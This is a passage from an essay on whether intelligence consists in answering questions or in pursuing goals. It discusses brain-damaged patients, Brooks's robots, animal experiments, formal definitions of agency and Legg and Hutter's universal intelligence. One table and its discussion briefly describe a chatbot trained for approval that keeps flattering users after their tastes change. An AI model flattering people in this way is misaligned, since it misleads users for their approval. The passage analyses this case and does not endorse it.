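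A second candidate is drive. Patients with damage to the upper inner part of the frontal lobes are slow even on very simple tasks. In one experiment, they averaged 821 milliseconds to respond, compared with 607 for healthy people and between 533 and 643 for other frontal patients. Shallice and Cipolotti treat the damaged region as the source of something like will and concentration. Few people would call someone less intelligent for pressing a button a fifth of a second later. If a lack of drive explained why a patient could not organise his day, it would be natural to say that his intelligence was intact but he had trouble getting started.

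EVR's problem looks more like a loss of the ability to value things. Schneider and Koenigs describe a gambling game, developed for patients like him, in which people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players gradually learn to avoid the losing decks and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the losing decks and don't develop this sweating response. In 1997, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported that some patients continued to choose badly even after working out the correct strategy. Similar patients may prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, but choose the third over the first. Others keep choosing a food after they have eaten their fill of it.

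It isn't obvious whether a loss of valuing reduces intelligence, because ordinary speech supports both answers. Someone who knows which deck loses money and keeps drawing from it is behaving foolishly, and people often call good judgement intelligent, as well as good reasoning. But they also call a friend clever even when he is so disorganised that he keeps missing trains.

Wechsler's definition of intelligence favours the first reading, since it includes acting purposefully and dealing effectively with one's environment. Yet such patients do well on the Wechsler scales, so a patient can score highly after losing much of what Wechsler said the scales were meant to measure. The scales might be too narrow, or his definition might include things that most people would call character or self-control.

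### What a few patients can show

One sound case of an injury that removes the ability to organise a day but spares the ability to answer questions well would show that the two abilities are different. EVR and the three head-injured patients come close to being such cases. But organising a day may be harder than taking a test. Mild damage to a single ability would then show up first in daily life, just as a runner with a mild injury may manage level ground but fail on a hill. To rule this out, researchers need other patients who do badly on the tests but organise well.

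In *Strategy application disorder*, Burgess (2000) reports similar striking differences between multitasking tests and two standard frontal tests, verbal fluency and card sorting. Roca and colleagues later compared seven patients with damage to area 10 and eight with frontal damage elsewhere. The area 10 patients were worse at multitasking but less impaired at abstract reasoning and at holding back a response. Differences in task difficulty alone can't easily explain this pattern, though 15 people are too few for much confidence.

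Studying these patients can't show which ability deserves the name "intelligence". If a treatment restored EVR's ability to choose a restaurant and keep a job without changing any of his test scores, some people would say he had become more intelligent and others would say he had recovered his self-control. A larger study wouldn't settle that disagreement.

These patients did pursue some goals. EVR started a business, and the three patients worked at their sums for minutes at a time. Their goals lapsed or led nowhere, but they would still count as intelligent under a version of the goal criterion that requires only some goal pursuit.

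EVR had also spent 35 years learning how the world works while he could still act effectively in it. His later answers may have depended on that history. Two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old behaved much as he did, but they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems when asked. Perhaps people need to be able to control their own conduct to learn good answers to such problems, even if they can keep those answers after losing that ability.

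## Rats, wasps, robots and the tests for goal pursuit

The frontal patients could answer questions but had trouble acting on what they knew. Animals and robots without language are the opposite case. A rat can find food, for example, but can't tell anyone where to look for it. If pursuing goals were enough for intelligence, the rat would be intelligent, and a very simple machine might be too. Whether we should accept that depends on what counts as pursuing a goal, since a lot of useful behaviour may be only a reaction to whatever is in front of the animal or machine.

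### A robot that collected soda cans

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT built robots that answered no questions. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argued that AI research had begun with the wrong design, in which a central program received a symbolic description of the world, reasoned about it and issued commands. He thought a robot mostly didn't need such a description, because it could sense the world again whenever it needed information. He also argued that elephants' inability to play chess is no reason to dismiss their intelligence as unworthy of study.

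Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer of Allen, the first robot, kept the robot away from obstacles by treating every sonar echo as a push that grew weaker with distance. A second layer set a random direction every ten seconds or so. A third detected distant places and steered the robot towards them. The upper layers could override the lower ones, but obstacle avoidance kept running.

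A later robot, Herbert, had a job. Brooks's student Jonathan Connell programmed it to wander around offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. It worked like this:

1. Herbert moved about, using 30 infrared sensors to follow walls and avoid obstacles.
2. A laser system measured the shapes in front of it, up to about 12 feet away. When something looked like a can, this module drove the robot until the arm was in line with it.
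3. The module didn't tell the arm that there was a can. The arm's own modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search.
4. Sensors on the hand found the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it.
5. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed.
6. When the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

Fifteen behaviours moved Herbert's arm. None of the robot's behaviour modules sent messages to any other. Each was connected to the sensors and to a network that selected which commands reached the motors. Because no module relied on a particular event coming next, Herbert handled surprises well. If a person put a can into its hand, the fingers closed and the arm pulled back, just as they did when Herbert found a can itself.

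To anyone watching, Herbert seemed to be trying to collect cans, but no part of it contained that goal. Brooks himself wrote that in these robots "seemingly goal-directed behavior emerges" from simpler behaviours that aren't directed at goals. Critics took his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* to mean that a robot should have no inner model of the world. In a later remark quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he called that criticism invalid. He had rejected explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models of the world.

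One of his own robots, though, had something close to an explicit goal. Toto wandered along walls and corridors, and each time it came to a new landmark, one of its modules began to represent that place. Modules for neighbouring places formed links. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread link by link from the module for that place and steered Toto there from wherever it was. Toto therefore had an internal state that corresponded to its destination, although it stored no route.

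### The argument from evolution's timetable

Brooks also argued that acting is the hard part of intelligence because it took most of evolutionary history to develop. By his dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "all rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

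He considered the alternative that symbols were the key invention and that later progress was fast because of them. He replied that mobile robots built around symbols had performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about the robots of 1990, but it is weak evidence for a claim about 3.5 billion years of evolution.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) suggested another explanation. People may have developed their higher abilities so fast because language lets each generation teach the next, which is much quicker than passing things on through genes. If so, the short time is little evidence that reasoning is simple.

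The timetable is also an unreliable guide to difficulty, because a step that took evolution a long time may have been hard or may have brought little advantage until conditions changed. Brooks counts only from the previous step, but one could just as well count from the beginning and say that reasoning took 3.5 billion years to appear, which makes it look very hard. His argument does show that much competence came before language, and that judging intelligence by answers alone leaves out nearly all of it.

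Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets*, whose title is adapted from Brooks's, makes a similar complaint about language models. The post describes them as very sophisticated "calculators" for words and rejects Turing's idea that language without a body is a sufficient test. It is a short announcement of a book chapter and mostly states this view without arguing for it.

### Kirsh's reply

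Kirsh agreed that creatures can do a surprising amount without thinking. He gave the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where a player can try a piece in a gap and see whether it fits. One correct placement never spoils another, so the player relies mostly on sight and doesn't need to plan ahead. Kirsh called such behaviour situation-determined, meaning that what the creature can perceive now is enough to determine what it should do next.

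He thought this kind of control would fail wherever the right action depends on something the creature can't perceive. His examples were predicting what other agents will do, preparing for dangers still out of sight, following a recipe, taking advice, solving problems such as working out how much paper a parcel needs, and creative activities such as conversation and music.

Making tea for guests involves several of these. A robot like Herbert could do the pouring and stirring. But somebody first has to work out how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour, and they can't work these out just by looking around the kitchen.

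Kirsh argued that such tasks need concepts. To have the concept of red, in his sense, a creature must recognise what red things have in common and be able to consider that some other thing might be red too. He treated having a concept as an ability, so a neural network with no recognisable symbols could still have concepts.

Two of Kirsh's arguments concern goals directly. Herbert had at most one goal, but a household robot that makes a midnight snack has to balance taste, diet, cost and what will be left for breakfast. Kirsh thought that fixed priorities, such as hunger first and then thirst, would soon break down because the importance of each desire depends on the others. His second argument is about failure. When the usual fixes don't work, a radio repairman reasons about what could cause the fault. A robot that responds to failure by trying a simpler behaviour can't do that unless its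 designer has worked out every possible fault beforehand.

Brooks had a general answer to people who said that his robots couldn't do some task. Nobody complains that a medical program can't climb mountains, he wrote, and his group should be allowed to make progress step by step as everyone else does. This is a reasonable plea for patience, but it doesn't answer Kirsh's argument that more steps of the same kind would not be enough. Toto, which Brooks described after Kirsh had submitted his paper in 1987, partly does. Its map let it act on places it couldn't currently sense, and with a destination as well, it had moved some way towards what Kirsh was asking for.

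### The same end by different means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James proposed a mark of mind that seems to separate Toto from a falling stone. He compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers it, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo moves towards Juliet, and if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs over it or goes round. James's mark of mind is this ability to change the path while keeping the same end, which the filings lack because their path is fixed.

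This is close to the goal pursuit over time that the frontal patients found so difficult, and it's attractive as a test because it's easy to observe. But reaching one end by many routes can't be enough by itself, because the routes may vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the end. Herbert also passes the test, since it reached cans on all sorts of cluttered desks with different movements each time. Even a marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point.

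One way to test whether an animal is pursuing a goal is to interfere and see how it copes. The best-known story of this kind is about a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. Then she comes out and pulls it in. If somebody moves the cricket a short distance while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had made one wasp do this forty times. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, for such mindless repetition, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the wasp a standard example of behaviour that only looks intelligent.

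In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story back to its sources and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Fabre himself had seen other wasps of the same kind give up the inspection after two or three rounds and drag the cricket straight in. Later observers also saw both patterns. Some wasps do repeat the inspection endlessly some of the time, but writers on the mind went on retelling the version in which it always happens.

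Even the wasp that rechecks her burrow forty times may be less foolish than she seems, because whatever keeps moving her cricket might also have got into the burrow. A person who found their front door open would check the house, and would probably check again if it happened the next day. Handling one disturbance badly doesn't show that a creature lacks goals, since many people who can't stop checking the stove still have them.

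### Jays that store tomorrow's breakfast

A stricter test is whether an animal can act for a need it doesn't have yet. Caroline Raby and colleagues published such a test in *Nature* in 2007, using western scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it later.

The birds lived in a cage with separate compartments. For six days, each jay woke up in one of two end rooms and was confined there for the early morning, spending three mornings in each. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. During this time the birds ate only powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide, so no jay could learn from experience that hiding food in the room without breakfast was useful. Then, one evening, the researchers gave them whole pine nuts and trays of sand in both rooms. The jays buried about three times as many nuts in the room where they had gone hungry.

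Jays might hide food in places they connect with hunger, which would require no foresight. A second experiment partly addressed this possibility by providing breakfast in both rooms, always peanuts in one and always dog kibble in the other. When the birds could hide either food, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room, as if to have a choice in the morning. Hunger can't explain this pattern, but a built-in habit of spreading each kind of food around might, since such a habit would be useful to a bird whose stores get robbed.

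So it is uncertain whether the jays thought about the next morning. It is much harder to argue that they were only reacting to what was in front of them, because the two sand trays gave no sign of which room would be short of food the next day, and the birds had to rely on what they remembered.

### Does the rat press because of the food?

Psychologists can test more cleanly whether an animal performs an action for its outcome by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal still does it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the classic version of this test in 1981.

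1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever, which delivers one kind of food pellet. They also get a second kind of pellet, which arrives whatever they do.
2. The experimenters take the lever away and let the rats eat. One group receives lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, after eating the kind of pellet that they used to earn. The other group becomes ill after eating the free kind. Rats soon avoid a food that has been followed by illness.
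3. The lever comes back, but pressing it now delivers nothing. The experimenters count the presses.

The rats that had become averse to the earned pellet pressed less than the others.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation. On the simplest theory of habit, food strengthens a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the rat needn't learn what pressing produces. Both groups had formed the same connection, so on this theory they should have pressed equally often. Both had been equally ill, so a general fear of eating, or of the experimenters, should have affected them alike. Pressing never made a rat ill, because the lever was absent when the illness was induced. No pellets arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by tasting one that pressing now produced something nasty.

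The remaining explanation is that the rats had learned separately that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is bad, and combined the two facts for the first time in the test. Because the expected outcome guided their behavior, the rats are agents in the sense used here.

Practice can change whether a rat presses a lever in pursuit of a goal. Adams found in 1982 that rats with 100 rewarded presses behind them pressed less once the food had lost its value, but rats with 500 kept pressing out of habit. Watching the rats press, without changing the food's value, would not have revealed this difference.

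People can fail this test too. Some of the patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, which is a milder way to make an outcome worthless. Herbert would clearly fail as well. If soda cans lost all their value, it would keep collecting them until somebody switched it off, because no part of it connects its movements with what cans are worth.

The devaluation test shows that an outcome guides an act, but not how far ahead the animal looks or whether it imagines anything. The experimenter must also be able to change the outcome's value, and it isn't obvious how to make an outcome worthless to a machine.

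### A definition in terms of what would change

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, proposes a formal definition that applies to both animals and machines. Under this definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different amount if its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

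Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can step left or right, but there is ice, so it moves the way it intended with probability p and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. A mouse that tries to go right gets the cheese with probability

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this comes to 0.70, against 0.30 for trying to go left, so the mouse tries to go right. If the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1, trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that learns this over many rounds will start trying to go left.

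Changing the ice is a better test. The cheese stays on the right, but the mouse now slips the wrong way three times out of four, so p = 0.25. Stepping right, as before, succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse should step left in order to slide right. A mouse that had only learned to approach the smell of cheese would still step right.

The method can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it finishes, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. That would show that its position had mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues build such comparisons into a procedure that uses a series of experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for. They prove that the procedure gives correct results if, among other assumptions, agents always choose the best available option and can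 learn of each change. Real animals and machines will meet those assumptions only roughly.

### Four systems under the definition

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If somebody replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on below 19 degrees, and the room keeps getting colder. Because it doesn't adapt to the change, the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say something similar about programs that learn by trial and error for a reward. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy usually doesn't once training ends and it is frozen.

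The table applies the definition to three more systems. Only the verdict in the first row comes from the paper. The others are expectations based on reasoning, and experiments might prove them wrong.

| System | Change in what its actions do | Agent by itself? | Agent together with the process that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater starts to cool the room | No | Yes, the designers would have built it differently |
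| Calibrated predictor | Gloomy forecasts about a bank start to calm its customers | No | Not where the bank is concerned, if training ignores the effects of answers |
| Chatbot trained for approval | Users start to dislike flattery | Mostly no | Yes, new ratings would train it to flatter less |
| Tool-using agent with an order to place | The "order" button starts to cancel orders | Yes, if it notices and orders some other way | Yes |

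Scientist AI could be the calibrated predictor if it worked as its designers intend. It might report the customers' new reaction if somebody asked, but it shouldn't make its forecasts gloomier to calm the customers.

The chatbot is a less clear case. Once its training is over, it will go on flattering users even if their tastes generally change. Yet it might stop at once if a user wrote, "I can't stand flattery." *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which bases its account of agency on Kenton's, describes this as adapting to context without changing the model. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that language models may also change their behaviour for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. A chatbot that becomes blunter because the user asked in capital letters hasn't adapted to the effects of its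 answers. The definition doesn't settle how far language models pursue goals, which is something to measure.

The tool-using agent should do best, as long as it checks the results of its actions. It presses "order", reads that the order has been cancelled, and writes to the supplier instead. The whole agent loop adapts, including the page that the tool returns, while the weights of the model inside it stay fixed.

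### What counts as changing a policy

Ryan Carey, commenting on *Discovering Agents*, zac_kenton's 2022 post announcing the paper, thought the definition worked well once somebody had drawn the right diagram. But applying it to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy. He doubted that there were objective answers to questions such as whether a spinal reflex counts as one, or whether an ant decides to fight because it wants to save its queen.

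In the discussion on *discovering agents*, one of the paper's authors replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex and the ant's decision therefore get their agency from evolution, as the thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The author also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves because they can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved. Humans would belong to this class, but the ant probably wouldn't.

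The narrower class is the one that matters for intelligence. If a system could get its agency from whatever made it, every animal reflex would count, and so would a mousetrap. The rats in the devaluation experiment had agency of their own, because they adapted within days without their species having to evolve differently.

Carey's worry applies to learned behaviour as well as reflexes. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations, so a rat that learns to avoid a pellet has followed the same policy throughout, one that includes "stop pressing if the pellet made you ill". The same is true of the robot that looks up its actions in an enormous table. If the "order" button began to cancel orders, the robot's observations would differ, and the table's entry for that history would be to write to the supplier. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether one compares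 the table's entries, which stay fixed, or the robot's behaviour, which changes. Kenton and colleagues get a definite answer by separating the rule that applies within one round from the learning between rounds. This is easy for the mouse, but when a life isn't divided into rounds, somebody has to choose where to separate the two.

### Agents and devices

Another approach avoids that choice by looking only at what a system does. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compared two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device hypothesis gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will do whatever serves it. If both kinds are equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule gives

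P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where

A = Σ w(g) × P(behaviour | pursuit of goal g)

D = Σ w(r) × P(behaviour | rule r)

The sums run over all the goals and rules under consideration, and the weights w measure how plausible each one was beforehand. The three tried this on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

Suppose an object is moving around a grid of 100 squares, and there is only one serious agent hypothesis and one serious device hypothesis. The numbers here are invented. The agent hypothesis is that the object wants to reach one particular square. Any of the 100 squares might have been the goal, so this hypothesis gets a weight of 0.01, but it gives each observed move a probability of 0.9. The device hypothesis is that the object follows the rule "go straight and turn right at walls". This is one of ten simple rules, so it gets a weight of 0.1, but it gives each observed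 move a probability of 0.5. After one such move, the chance that the object is an agent is 0.009 / 0.059, or about 15%. After ten, it is about 97%.

This is a probabilistic version of James's test. When Romeo goes around the wall, the assumption that he wants to reach Juliet predicts his path better than any short rule about which way he turns.

Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short for a goal to explain it any better than a rule can. They also object that a method that considers only what actually happens may count something as an agent because it is useful by accident, like the rock in the pipe. The robot with the table of actions poses a similar problem. It would count as an agent because an observer would do much better to say "it wants the shop to make a profit" than to write out the table.

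The second objection is more serious, since agency is supposed to concern why a system acts. But Kenton's approach needs somebody who can interfere with the system, or at least knows what would happen if they did. Orseau and his co-authors need only a recording, which may be all that is available for a wild animal seen from a distance.

### Agency relative to a frame

Whether the thermostat was an agent depended on whether its designers counted as part of the system. David Abel and colleagues generalised this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). Philosophers of biology have proposed that an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt. Abel and colleagues argued that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a reference frame that the observer chooses, so one can measure its agency only relative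 to a frame.

Whether a system adapts depends on which parts and what period an observer includes. A thermostat observed for one evening doesn't adapt, but its factory, observed over ten years, includes engineers who respond to complaints. Observers have even more freedom when they choose a goal. If any end state can count as one, an observer can say that a stone rolling downhill was pursuing the bottom, which it reaches very efficiently.

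Agency depends on the frame but is still a matter of fact, like a train's speed, which depends on what one measures it against. Once an observer has fixed the boundary, the period and the goal, it is a fact whether the rat changes its behaviour when the pellet loses its value. A supporter of the goal criterion could also argue that some frames are better than others. The rat's skin is a natural boundary, since almost everything that makes the rat press or stop pressing is inside it.

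Still, this dependence is awkward for anyone who thinks that intelligence consists in pursuing goals, because we don't usually think a creature becomes more or less intelligent when an observer draws a wider boundary around it. Miehling and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which helps a little. They grade systems by how the systems produce actions, represent the results and adapt. A thermostat has no model of results and doesn't adapt. A robot gripper models how its force moves an object, and updates its settings when a grip fails. A human can also ask what would have happened if she had acted otherwise, and can give up a whole strategy. These grades all concern finding means to an end, and leave aside whether the system chose that end.

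### Whether pursuing goals could be enough

A thermostat could pass Kenton's test with a few more lines of code. Each morning it would switch the heater on for ten minutes and record whether the room got warmer or colder. If the room got colder, it would reverse its rule for the rest of the day. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would adapt to the change the next morning. It would keep the same goal, change its means when circumstances changed, and need no help from its designers, so under the definition it would be an agent, and even a "proper" one.

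Hardly anyone would say that a thermostat thinks, so goal pursuit in the minimal sense isn't enough for intelligence, if intelligence means having thought or reason. The thermostat is roughly the same kind of counterexample to the goal criterion as Block's machine is to the answering criterion, though unlike Block's machine it would be cheap to build.

A defender could consistently accept the result and say that the thermostat has a tiny amount of intelligence. Choi's scale from logic gates to brains treats answering in much the same way. But that leaves the question of what the rat has more of, and "goals" is a poor answer because the thermostat already has one.

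The other solution is to require a system to do more than pursue a single goal in a single room. Ward ties agency to adapting robustly "in a range of general environments", and he thinks that this makes it more plausible that a system has beliefs about how the world works. The modified thermostat can't adapt this broadly. It can discover that a heater cools, but not that a window is open. The rat can learn what a lever does, which foods make it ill and how to get around a maze, and it can combine things it learned separately. The jays seem to use what happened on past mornings to prepare for the next one.

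Pursuing goals seems sufficient for intelligence if the range of goals and situations is wide enough. If a creature without language kept finding new ways to reach different goals in unfamiliar places, it would be strange to deny that it was intelligent because it couldn't answer questions. Most people already think about apes and crows this way. But these animals seem to be intelligent because of the learning, memory and reasoning they need to succeed so widely. Kirsh's tea-maker is an extreme case of this wide-ranging success. Anyone who could manage the guests, the cups and the tray would know the answers to many questions about them, though they might lack the words to give those answers.

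Supporters of the answering criterion can accept all this, since they never said that a creature must answer questions to be intelligent. The animal evidence also doesn't show that intelligence requires goals. A jay can be intelligent because of how it provides for tomorrow, but this isn't evidence that an oracle is unintelligent because it doesn't.

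## Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as achieving goals

A thermostat that pursues one goal in one room is hardly intelligent, and a shop manager's profit depends on the rent as well as the manager's intelligence. These problems suggest that a definition based on goals has to cover many goals and many situations. The best-known attempt is in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also expressed this definition as a formula, so one can calculate how a system that only answers questions would compare with one that plans.

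### Where the definition came from

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions by psychologists, including Wechsler's. Walter Dearborn called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and Walter Bingham called it the ability to solve new problems. Legg and Hutter found three features common to the definitions. The definitions describe someone dealing with an environment or a problem. They connect intelligence with success, which implies a goal. They also stress learning, which implies that the person doesn't know the environment in advance and has to cope with a range of possibilities.

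However, Legg and Hutter grouped these ten together because they seemed similar. They discussed others separately, including two that fit the answering criterion better: Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" and V. A. C. Henmon's "capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". They replied that Terman's definition only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. Against Henmon's, they asked whether a library is intelligent, and argued that information is just data unless something can use it effectively. This argument works against libraries but not against an oracle that reasons, because the oracle uses its information every time it works out an answer.

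Another definition, signed by 52 experts, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter said that these abilities help us achieve goals, and that intelligence is the effect of having them. But one could just as well say that the abilities themselves are intelligence, and that they lead to success in achieving goals.

Legg and Hutter allowed that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having any goal. They left this possibility out of their definition because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is a reason to measure intelligence by goals, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in achieving them.

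### The formula

The score of a system is

Υ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

- π is the system's policy, the rule that gives its next action for each history.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the policy's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all environments. An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The sum includes every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
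- V is the total reward that the policy can expect in an environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. This depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs the program.
- 2⁻ᴷ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in K halves it.

The definition uses rewards because people can't explain a goal in words to a rat, or to most machines. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. In the formula, the goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but an agent might have to win a game or fill a shelf to earn it.

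There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligent systems should prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests already rely on this preference. The expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

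The weights also reduce the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, an intelligent player says yes every time. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round, and a player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Adding this exception generally makes the game's program longer, so this version has less weight than the one without it, and the intelligent player does better on average. This is a good answer to the problem of the rent, since a manager who does well only because of cheap premises would lose that advantage if judged across all possible shops.

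### A question as an environment that lasts one step

Answering a question fits Legg and Hutter's formula as a very short environment. The environment sends the system a question, then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, and no reward after that. An exam is a longer environment in which no answer affects the next question.

A system that only answers therefore gets some credit, but it can lose reward when its current action affects what it can earn later. Legg and Hutter's example is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns 1/32 on the first turn, 1/64 on the second, and so on. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the system slides down and earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. A system that always takes the best immediate reward stays at the bottom and collects 1/16 in total. One that looks two turns ahead climbs again after each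 slide and collects 1/3. An oracle could explain, if asked, that climbing earns more, but it would have to climb to get the reward.

Legg and Hutter criticised other tests for leaving such cases out. The C-Test, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, consists of finding the missing letter in series such as "a, d, g, j", which are graded by complexity. They objected that it is limited to passive environments, which the system's answers don't affect. They made the same complaint about a test by W. D. Smith, which scores a system's answers to a series of problems, and added that "succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator". This means that such tests miss part of intelligence, but a system that only answers questions could still have some.

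The formula sets no minimum score for a system to count as intelligent. A system that acts at random scores low, but above zero, because some environments give rewards no matter what it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low because it can only play chess. It scores below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, since that program learns a little in many environments.

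Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cited Legg and Hutter against the claim that current language models have general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula supports this argument less than their one-sentence definition does, because an excellent oracle would have some universal intelligence under the formula. Anyone who denied that the oracle was intelligent would have to choose and defend a threshold.

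### An answerer and a planner

Suppose there are only three environments: a single question about pricing candles, a ten-step task such as filling a shelf, and a task that changes along the way, such as running a shop while customers' tastes shift. The answerer is perfect on the question but poor at the other two. The planner answers slightly less well but can carry out both tasks. All the numbers are invented.

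| Environment | K | Weight (2⁻ᴷ) | Answerer's reward | Planner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ten-step task | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Changing task | 8 | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding gives

answerer: 0.0625 + 0.0016 + 0.0004 ≈ 0.0645

planner: 0.0500 + 0.0141 + 0.0027 ≈ 0.0668

The planner does far better on two of the three environments, but its total score is only about 4% higher. The single question has about three quarters of the total weight because its program is so short.

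If the shortest program for the ten-step task had 7 bits instead of 6, the task's weight would fall from 1/64 to 1/128, and the totals would become about 0.0637 for the answerer and 0.0598 for the planner. The answerer would then be ahead, although neither system had changed.

### Dependence on the reference machine

K can change in this way because programming languages differ. A language with a built-in command for doing something ten times might save a bit on the ten-step task. The saving has a limit, since one can always write a program that translates one language into the other. K can change by at most the length of that translator, whatever the environment. But within that limit K can change by different amounts for different environments, and in the example a single bit reversed the order.

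*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. The paper studies AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it exactly. AIXI also needs a reference machine to set these weights, and it is guaranteed the highest score only if the same machine is used to grade it.

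Leike and Hutter gave AIXI a bad machine in the following way:

1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Choose a language in which a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but pays nothing ever again if it does anything else.
3. AIXI now starts out almost certain that any other action would be disastrous. As long as the policy promises more than a tiny reward, AIXI sticks to it.
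4. Because AIXI never tries anything else, it never finds out that the threat is empty.

An AIXI of this kind can score as close to the minimum as we like on an ordinary machine if its policy is bad enough. Leike and Hutter also proved that if we change the machine used for grading instead of the agent, then for some machines doing nothing scores almost as well as the best possible policy. The languages involved needn't make ordinary programs much longer. If AIXI must follow a given policy whenever that policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits.

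A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem. When it predicts a sequence that follows some computable rule, changing the language changes its total number of errors by at most a fixed amount. It sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. An agent that expects a button to do harm, and so never presses it, doesn't get the evidence that could correct its assumption.

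Leike and Hutter give an example in which the same agent predicts badly or well depending on whether it considers future rewards. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a bad machine can make AIXI get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. But if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it predicts well, because no threat about the future can influence it. The difficulty in this example comes from pursuing reward over time, not from prediction.

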